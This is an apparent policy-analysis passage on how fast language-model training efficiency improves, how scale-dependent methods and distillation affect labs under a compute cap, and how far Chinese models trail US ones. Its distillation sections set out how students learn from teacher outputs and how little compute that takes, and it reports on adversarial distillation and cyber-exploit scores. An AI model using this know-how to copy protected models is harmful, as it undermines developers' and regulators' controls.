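*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which imply that costs halve every 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two are for the cost of training a model, and the third is for the cost of running one. The post attributes the fall in running costs mostly to distillation. Because the estimates measure different things, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

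Better data may account for more of the progress than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models from scratch, combining model designs published between 2019 and 2025 with text collections from the same years. Each run used up to 10^19 FLOP. At that size, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score twelvefold, while the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, the two changes reduced it by a factor of only 1.57 a year.

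Patel and Han list several reasons why their result is so far below threefold. Their models were too small to benefit from some improvements, they tested no post-training or synthetic data, and their score came from ten fairly easy tests. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text.

The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters. The last column uses the catch-up formula with a compute ratio of 10, assuming new methods reach the capped labs immediately.

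| Estimate | Coverage | Efficiency gain per year | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training of very small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 5.1 years |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Mostly pre-training, leading models | 6× | 1.3 years |
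| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up models, 2023–2025 | 60× | 7 months |

Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of improvement has an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year. The low figures come from experiments that leave out post-training, so they probably understate what a capped lab could achieve. The highest figures include gains from distillation and depend on trend lines fitted to a few models. A rate of several times a year seems likely, but the estimates are too uncertain to justify fixing a treaty's schedule for lowering the cap.

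### Progress that depends on scale

A tenfold gain in efficiency every year is hard to reconcile with how models have changed. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's design should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two are fairly similar in structure.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers an explanation. The researchers first removed modern components from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes since 2012 made the small model only 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. So most of the 22,000-fold improvement had to come from something else.

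They then compared two designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it, processes the words of a passage in parallel during training. For each design they fitted a curve of the form loss = floor + A × C^(−α), where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows.

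Because the slopes differ, the Transformer's advantage depends on the amount of compute. On the fitted curves, the advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at one level of loss and 29 times more efficient at a lower level that took more compute to reach. Extrapolated to the scale of models in 2017, the advantage is about 77-fold.

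The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into model size. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The two methods perform about equally well within the range Kaplan's group tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute as models grow.

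At the scale of typical notable models in 2023, around 10^22 FLOP, the researchers estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× |
| All improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain from all the changes together might be only twentyfold. Most of the apparently steady progress may therefore have come from two discoveries whose benefits grew as developers trained larger models.

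The total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had about 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction can move the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The study included no experiments on data quality or post-training. Its first version, from November 2025, gave a much larger total.

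Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, instead attribute the gains mainly to many small changes that add up, and estimate progress at three to six times a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), by contrast, argues that the *Origin* study may even understate the role of scale. The *Origin* study assigns a constant twofold gain to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word. Later work that Forethought cites finds sevenfold and twentyfold gains, which increase with compute. But Forethought also cites a study of a kind of improvement that would favour capped labs. It found that data filtering helps less as compute grows, until not filtering at all works best.

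### What scale dependence means for capped labs

Suppose a new method has the same slope relative to today's designs as the Transformer had relative to the LSTM. If the top lab had 10 times a capped lab's compute, it would gain about 2.4 times as much from the method as the capped lab would. With 100 times the compute, it would gain about six times as much.

The effect on catch-up time is less direct, because once both labs use the new method, the capped lab still needs ten times more effective compute, measured by that method, to match its rival. Its delay grows only if later improvements also yield less at the cap than at the frontier. The value of g for a capped lab should therefore be the rate of progress at the cap's scale, but most published rates come from models whose compute was growing.

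Forethought estimates how much this correction matters, using the first version of the *Origin* study. When compute grew along its historical path, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, which means it grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. At that rate, a capped lab facing a compute ratio of 10 would need about 3.6 years to catch up, compared with 2.1 years at g = 3. A regime with an absolute ceiling could lower its cap by about half each year instead of by two thirds. But almost all of the progress at 10^18 FLOP came from the Transformer, so the 13-month figure is weak evidence for the rate in a period without another discovery of that size.

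Labs capped at 10^24 FLOP or more would keep all of these past gains, because the cap is well above the scale at which the Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe improve results. Their disadvantage would be in methods that nobody has found yet, and a cap may also slow the discovery of those methods. A method that greatly improves large models can look unimpressive in small ones, so a lab with no large runs might discard it. The *Origin* study raises the possibility of algorithms that do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, which only the top lab would be able to recognise.

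This result is compatible with Barnett's finding that researchers could have developed half of a sample of innovations with very little compute, because Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by how much they help. Capped labs could keep finding many modest improvements while missing the rare one that changes the slope.

Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, which weakens the case for also banning algorithmic research. It also concludes that a regime that keeps enlarging its biggest models cannot expect to hold back algorithmic progress, because scale makes good methods easier to notice. Both conclusions would apply in a two-tier regime, where the cap would restrain the national labs while growth at the international lab would produce new methods for it to guard.

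Forethought notes that larger training runs may open up types of improvement that smaller ones never revealed, so past rates may be a poor guide to future ones, in either direction. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, seems to work poorly below a certain model size, because a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from. That suggests dependence on scale, but no one has measured it cleanly.

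### Differences between developers

Estimates of a single rate for all labs hide large differences between them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses regression to split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, the exam-style test, into parts explained by compute, release date and developer, and a remainder specific to the model.

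Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. The best model in the first part of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last part was GPT-4.5, trained with roughly 5,000 times as much compute. Over the same period, methods available across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold, or by a factor of three to four a year. A top lab with far more compute than its rivals would therefore keep much of its lead even if its methods leaked.

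That conclusion depends on the size of the ratio. If the ratio were only 10, shared progress of 7.5-fold would nearly cancel it in under two years. Commercial secrecy did not stop the 7.5-fold gain, which occurred while leading companies were publishing less and less.

Differences between developers are much larger among smaller models. Microsoft's small models were about 61 times more compute-efficient than those of the small developers used as the baseline, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times more efficient. At g = 3, a secret 61-fold advantage would be worth about 3.7 years of progress to a top lab. If the secret leaked, the capped labs would gain those years. But a capped lab could equally have the advantage, which would more than offset a compute ratio of 10.

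Mertens and colleagues include good datasets and teacher models among the possible sources of this advantage, so not all of it has to be secret knowledge about algorithms. Microsoft's Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic data. Some of the 61-fold difference may therefore be distillation, which a capped lab could not repeat without a teacher model.

Efficiency varies widely even within one company. After adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. On a test of difficult mathematics, the difference was 186-fold. Specialisation probably explains part of this, since a developer can tune a model for mathematics at the expense of other skills. An inspector who knew the size of a planned training run and who was training the model would still have only a rough idea of how capable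 it would be. A cap meant to enforce an absolute ceiling on capability would need a wide safety margin, because it would have to hold for the most efficient model as well as the average one.

Training small models to a fixed standard also came to require much less compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute the reductions about equally to proprietary and shared methods. Secrecy can therefore slow the spread of a given capability, but shared methods alone accounted for a large part of the fall in this period. The standard was also low, models had already passed it in January 2023, and the most extreme reductions may not carry over to harder tasks.

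### AI systems that do AI research

All these rates describe research done mostly by people. AI companies now report that their own models speed up their research, and Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that this will accelerate progress dramatically before 2030. A cap on training compute would directly limit a lab's ability to build an AI researcher, but not its ability to run one, which takes inference compute.

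Once a capped lab has trained a model good enough to do useful research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow without another large training run. The copies could search for better algorithms, and they may be particularly good at improving training data. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. If most progress comes from data, a capped lab might gain a lot this way. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow this kind of automated progress but not stop it.

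*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether AI progress could become self-sustaining in a lab whose chips and human staff stay constant, which is close to the position of a capped lab that cannot expand. In the model, AI progress feeds back into research because more capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI does more work per chip on those tasks. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, which happens in 49% of simulations based on recent trends. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, on which the published estimates disagree.

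The model also contains the main argument for the top lab. Older models of research treat workers as interchangeable, so that enough weak researchers equal one excellent researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the new model, research consists of many tasks that all have to get done, and people must do whatever the AI cannot, so those tasks limit how fast the research can go.

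With unlimited copies of its AI model, a lab's research output is at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what its human staff could do alone. Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. At that value, the limit is about 62 times the human output for a capped lab whose model can do 80% of the tasks, and about 366 times for a top lab whose model can do 90%.

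The top lab keeps its advantage when the number of copies is limited. Suppose the labs have human staffs of equal size, and the capped lab runs AI labour equivalent to 1,000 researchers per human, while the top lab runs the equivalent of 100. Tadepalli's formula gives the capped lab about 52 times the output of its human staff alone, and the top lab about 68 times. The shares of 80% and 90% are invented for illustration, but they show how a modest advantage in capability can outweigh ten times as many copies.

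The share of tasks that AI can do can't exceed 100%, so Fogelson and colleagues' theorem about bounded measures implies that the gap between the two labs' shares will eventually close. But research output depends on the share left for people. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the limit on output tenfold, as does going from zero to 90%. The top lab could therefore keep pulling ahead in research even while the two labs' models looked almost equal on a list of tasks.

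A shortage of training compute would also affect the tiers differently. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. Epoch AI argues that if much past progress came from scaling up a few methods, automated researchers might not advance quickly without larger training runs. The top lab could do those runs, but a capped lab's AI researchers could only look for methods that work under the cap. Epoch AI does not think this rules out very fast progress, since automated researchers might find such methods or build better data.

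Automated research seems to be a greater threat to keeping capped labs below a fixed danger level than to keeping them behind the top lab. A top lab with better AI researchers and enough chips to run them should stay ahead if it uses them. But a lab like MAGIC might decline to use them on safety grounds, and capped labs with many adequate AI researchers could then overtake it. Even if the top lab stays ahead, the capped labs may reach the danger level sooner than any rate measured on human research would suggest. A government that lowers the cap once a year would then be relying on an outdated estimate.

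### Rates from a world without caps

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Every estimate of algorithmic progress based on released models comes from this period of rapid growth. Better methods and larger runs arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, and harder still how fast methods would have improved if the runs had stopped growing.

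A cap would also give researchers a stronger reason to work on efficiency. Developers today can often get a better model by buying more compute, but a capped lab could not. Mertens and colleagues found weak, statistically insignificant evidence that developers of smaller models are more efficient, possibly because experiments are easier to repeat at that size. If dozens of national labs concentrated on getting the most out of exactly 10^24 FLOP, they might progress faster at that scale than anyone has so far.

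Small models have improved with help from much larger ones, which supplied synthetic data, served as teachers and showed which ideas were worth pursuing. If the top lab kept its models and results to itself, capped labs would lose that help and would catch up more slowly than the measured rates. The experiments with fixed compute avoid some of these problems, but their models used at most 1/100,000 of the training compute that even the strictest proposed cap would allow.

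Epoch AI notes that the capabilities of leading models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is a more likely cause than methods that depend on scale. So progress can continue when training runs barely grow. But this is only a partial test of a cap, because those developers could still spend freely on experiments, data and reinforcement learning.

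## Experiments on learning from a stronger model's outputs

Small models have improved recently partly because they were trained on larger models' outputs, so a capped lab's prospects depend partly on whether it can train on the top lab's outputs. Researchers have studied this kind of training in controlled experiments, where they choose both the teacher and student models. In the better studies, they test the student before and after training.

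### How distillation works

A developer first collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. The teacher answers each one, ideally writing out its reasoning as well. The developer usually discards the wrong answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, give the quantity that training tries to reduce:

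loss = −Σ log P(r, a | x)

In this formula, x is a problem, r is the teacher's reasoning, a is its answer, and P is the probability that the student would write r and a when given x. The sum covers every problem the teacher solved. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to respond as the teacher did, and it carries some of that behaviour over to new problems. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), written reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student how to break a problem down as well as what to answer.

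A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. A student model trained on those probabilities learns more from each example than one trained only on the text, because the probabilities also show which other tokens the teacher was likely to produce. But many providers have restricted access to these probabilities because they make models easier to copy, so a lab that pays to use a model often gets only its text.

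A teacher model can also write practice problems with checkable answers, which the student model learns to solve by trial and error. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) applies this method to theoretical physics and notes that the teacher's ability limits what the student can learn from the problems.

### Why it needs so little compute

In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single score, while a teacher model provides a signal at every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that token-by-token feedback reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 100 when a model acts as its own teacher. A student's developer also avoids repeating the failed experiments that went into building the teacher.

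The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter model, which initially scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. Distillation from a larger Qwen3 model raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% and took 1,800 hours. Because Alibaba owned the teacher, the student could learn from the teacher's output probabilities. A capped lab that saw only the teacher's text should expect to save less processor time.

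The smallest runs use a tiny fraction of the compute that any proposed cap would allow. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), a run of 9.4 × 10^17 FLOP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 20.1% to 50.0%. That is about a millionth of the strictest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP. But the same run lowered the student's score on GPQA, a science test, from 11.2% to 1.0%.

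Broader training still takes little compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a set of about 800,000 examples in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), averaging about 5,400 tokens each. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on one pass through them would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a thousandth of the same cap.

A cap does restrict the initial training of the student, which takes the most compute. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. If the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on all of them, that took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP before any distillation, so a lab under the strictest cap could not legally have built it that way. A lab under a cap of 10^27 FLOP could train students with hundreds of times more compute.

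### A small student and two mathematics tests

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured how much a small student model gains from commercial models. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters. They trained it on roughly 5,000 problems from each of two tests, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

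| What the student trained on | GSM8K score | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, almost all of the gain came from the reasoning. The student can learn little from a bare number about how to reach it, but a worked solution contains a few simple steps that a small model can carry out. Some of the gain may come from the student learning to write down steps it could already do. On MATH, questions and answers alone produced most of the improvement, perhaps because the student learned from them what form an answer should take. The reasoning added only one to five percentage points.

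The number of steps probably explains much of this difference. A student that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 51% of three-step problems but only 11% of ten-step problems. Competition problems also require more mathematical knowledge, which a few thousand examples can't supply.

A more capable teacher would probably not have helped much. When Allouah and colleagues used an open teacher with only 7 billion parameters, the same student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, far below the teacher's own 87% and 62%. The student's size seems to have limited its scores, although more training problems might have raised them.

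Student models trained only on summaries of the commercial models' reasoning improved, but less than those trained on fuller reasoning. Final answers alone were generally less useful than summaries. A top lab that hid its models' reasoning would therefore slow its imitators but not stop them.

### When a much stronger teacher helps

Earlier studies reported a "capacity gap", in which a small student model learns less from a very strong teacher model than from a moderately strong one. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a strong teacher's reasoning may contain subtle steps that a small student can't absorb. If this were a general rule, a top lab would become harder to copy as it pulled ahead.

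Kajitsuka and colleagues tested how much the effect matters in practice. They first repeated earlier mathematics experiments, with students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and also measured how well each student did before distillation, which the original studies had not done. In most cases distillation had made the student worse. These students had already been trained extensively to follow instructions and solve problems, and imitating the teacher may have damaged some of what they knew, though the researchers leave the exact cause open.

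They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers' average score was more than 30 percentage points above the students'. Distillation usually helped on these tasks. In a comparison of teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, it consistently improved students on 11 of the 15. Eight of those 11 showed signs of a capacity gap, meaning that the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher. But on tasks where the two teachers differed widely in ability, the stronger teacher's students did as well or better.

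The stronger teacher helped mainly by solving more problems, which gave its students 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples on the two tasks where the difference was largest. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers gave both teachers' students the same number of examples. They ran most configurations only once, on tests of about 100 questions per task, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain.

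On three further tasks, where the gap between teachers and students was only 20 to 30 points, distillation did not reliably help. For a two-tier regime, these results mean distillation is most useful to capped labs on tasks where they are far behind. The pattern resembles Gan's model of diffusion, in which a follower copies less as the gap narrows. A capacity gap would also be a weak barrier, because a capped lab could train first on a moderately strong model's outputs and later on a stronger one's.

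### Larger students and agent tasks

Distillation also works on larger students. DeepSeek compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the other trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports average scores of 71.55 for the distilled version and 58.45 for the reinforcement learning version. The French company Mistral found a much smaller difference in a similar test, 60.71 against 58.91. DeepSeek also says that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, which favours a top lab with no cap.

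Most of these tests consist of short questions, but an agent works on a task over many steps, acting on a computer and responding to what happens. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) turned questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They collected about 8,100 successful attempts from each of four teachers, all on the same tasks, and used them to train two Qwen3 students. The scores below are from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate test of this kind of work.

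| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 8-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude was the best agent but the worst teacher. It finished tasks in an average of 3.8 turns and rarely looked at a file before changing it. DeepSeek-V3.2 took an average of 7.3 turns and checked its work as it went, which gave the students a procedure they could reuse. When Yang and colleagues stopped the larger student from learning to produce these checks, though it could still see them, its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. When they told Claude to inspect files first, the score of the student it taught rose from about 15% to 19.5%. Claude's own success rate on the training tasks also rose, from 88.7% to 95.4%.

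Training on about 15,000 of DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts raised the larger student's score from 3.4% to 24.3%. That was still far below its teacher's score of about 40% and GPT-5.5's 82%. Adding data seems to bring diminishing returns, since an earlier project with 32 times as many examples raised the same student's score only to 27.4%.

The student's size mattered more. Before training, the two students had almost the same score, 2.5% and 3.4%. Training on the same examples raised the smaller one's score to only 11.8%, less than half the larger one's result. A cap on training compute limits how large a student a lab can train well, and therefore how much that student can learn from any teacher. This is some reassurance for the top lab, at least on long tasks. But a cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow much larger students than any in these experiments.

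### What the top lab could release

Allouah and colleagues write that any developer faces a trade-off, because the outputs that make a model useful also make it easier to imitate. They add that distillation can spread capabilities that matter for safety. A commercial developer weighs these risks against revenue, while an international lab would have to weigh them against the benefits it owes its member states.

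The international lab could withhold its models and use them only for its own research. Capped labs would then have none of its outputs to train on. But the public could not use the best models in medicine, education and business, and outside researchers could not examine them. Capped labs could also still learn from one another. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best teacher in the agent experiments although it was the weakest agent, so a capped lab may find a good teacher among its peers.

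A less drastic policy is to release only finished products, such as a drug design or a repaired piece of software. This is how MAGIC would begin. A few hundred vetted results are very little to train on compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Most would not show how the model reached the result, although a mathematical proof consists of reasoning and a computer program can serve as a worked solution. The main drawback is that people outside the lab could not ask the model their own questions. The lab's staff would have to choose which diseases or software to work on, and they would never get to many useful small applications.

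Hiding a model's reasoning while selling access to it preserves most of its everyday usefulness, and commercial developers already do this. But users can no longer check how the model reached a conclusion. Xu, Robey and colleagues, in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, consider this a real loss when a model solves problems or makes decisions on people's behalf. The loss would be worse for an international lab, whose member states may want to check that its advice is sound and impartial. Hiding is also less practical for agents, because users need to see what an agent does when it works on a computer for them. Technical defences against distillation are at an early stage, so the top lab should not base its release policy on them.

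The remaining policy is to delay a new model's release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the talk *Antidistillation Sampling* that it is useful for closed models to stay ahead of open ones for a period, so that people can understand what the new models can do. Delay postpones all of the new model's benefits, including protective uses such as finding software flaws, but users eventually get the whole model.

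The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how long the top lab should wait before selling access. With a compute ratio of 10 and efficiency tripling each year, capped labs need 2.1 years to match the top lab unaided. Suppose a student model can learn a certain skill completely and almost at once from the top lab's outputs. If the top lab sells access after six months, its lead in that skill shrinks to six months. If it waits 2.1 years, distillation doesn't shorten its lead, because the capped labs would have caught up by then anyway. If efficiency grew 60-fold each year, a seven-month wait would be enough. For skills that students learn only in part, such as long agent tasks, the top lab could release sooner and lose less of its lead.

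Delay alone can't maintain an absolute ceiling. A model above the ceiling would remain too dangerous to copy however old it was, so the top lab would have to withhold it permanently or share only vetted products from it. For models below the ceiling, the best compromise looks like selling access to each one once the capped labs have nearly caught up with it. Kajitsuka and colleagues' results suggest that the labs could then learn little more from its outputs. Member states would have to accept paying for a lab whose newest models they could not use, which may be difficult if the founding agreement promises them access.

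## The gap between leading and following developers today

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have had to compete using far less compute than American ones. Their competition is the closest thing to a natural experiment on a two-tier regime. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage at about nine to one between the countries and about 3.5 to one between a leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart. American companies also plan to spend far more. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026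 alone.

### How chip controls differ from a cap

A cap would limit the size of a single training run, while chip controls limit how many advanced chips a company can get. A Chinese developer may still train as large a model as its chips allow. In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, released a few months earlier.

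A shortage of chips also limits work that a cap would not. Epoch AI points out that a developer with little compute finds it harder to run experiments and serve customers, as well as to train bigger models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and identified the total number of chips as the lasting American advantage. A capped lab would not necessarily face that shortage, so its methods might improve faster than those of Chinese developers have.

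Other differences make today's gap smaller than it could be under a well-run regime. Enforcement of the controls is partial. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. American developers also compete with one another and sell access to their models, so each has a reason to release its best work early, and followers can start learning from it at once. A single top lab would have no commercial rival and could withhold its models. The shortage of chips for research has the opposite effect, making today's gap larger, and nobody has measured which effect is greater.

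### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual estimate in mid-2026 was that Chinese models trailed the leading US models by about seven months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, every model at the top of the index came from the US, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described estimates of six to 12 months as a comfort to American companies and policymakers, and suggested that Kimi K3 had removed that comfort. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

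The most detailed government estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model's chance of solving a task is σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then finds when American models first reached DeepSeek V4's ability.

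On DeepSeek's own figures, the same model was only about two months behind. CAISI had committed itself to its set of tests in advance, and included some that are not public. The difference between DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varies widely between tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 100% |
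| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 32% | 71% |

Both models are near the maximum on the first two tests, so their scores are close, as Fogelson and colleagues' theorem predicts for bounded measures. On CAISI's combined scale, which has no maximum, GPT-5.5 leads by 460 points, and its odds of solving a given task are about 12 times higher. Comparing scores directly can therefore be misleading. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in April, which it describes as near parity.

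Another reason public tests understate how far followers are behind is that developers can tune their models to a test they know, and its questions may end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models with closed ones on 17 tests. The open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A regime that relied on published scores to monitor capped labs could therefore underestimate how far they trail the top lab, so it would do better to keep its own tests secret.

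### Looking backward and looking forward

A lag in months can be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag, or catch-up time, is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates both. They are equal if leader and follower advance steadily at the same speed, but not if the leader has just jumped ahead.

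The pseudonymous analyst first used the company Artificial Analysis's index, which heavily weights short programming jobs and agent tasks. Kimi K3 was only about 1.5 months behind on that index. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by its preliminary ECI score, and trend lines for the two countries gave a gap of about six months.

The forward-looking lag was longer. In April 2026, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than Kimi K3. If past trends continued, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The individual trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave just under nine months. These projections rest on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, which has no official ECI result. Kimi K3's score was preliminary. In October, SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gave a figure 2.5 points higher, which would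 shorten the backward-looking lag.

Unreleased models complicate the comparison. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. If American companies routinely hold models back longer than Chinese companies do, public releases understate the real lead.

### Open-weight models and computer security

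Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so the lag of open-weight models partly measures how far Chinese developers are behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones. Its estimate for the first months of 2026 was four months.

Epoch AI also gives the gap in points, which was about seven in the earlier estimate and eight in the later one. It found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that speed, eight points would take almost seven months, not four. A gap in points compares an open model with the best closed model of the day, so it widens as soon as a leader releases something much better. A backward-looking lag widens only as time passes, which probably explains the difference.

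The gap in points between American and Chinese models has both narrowed and widened. SCSP, an American policy institute, estimates from Epoch AI's chart that it was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and 9 in November 2025. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and China's Kimi K3 scored 158. By November, Bogaart and colleagues report, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. That is 16 points above Kimi K3, or more than a year's progress at the usual speed, although any better Chinese model released since July would reduce the difference. The gap is nearly always smaller when measured on the day of a Chinese release than on the day of an American one.

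The gap is larger in computer security than in general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. In a joint evaluation by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 also failed to make the target computer run code of its choosing on any of 41 tasks, while leading American models succeeded on 20.

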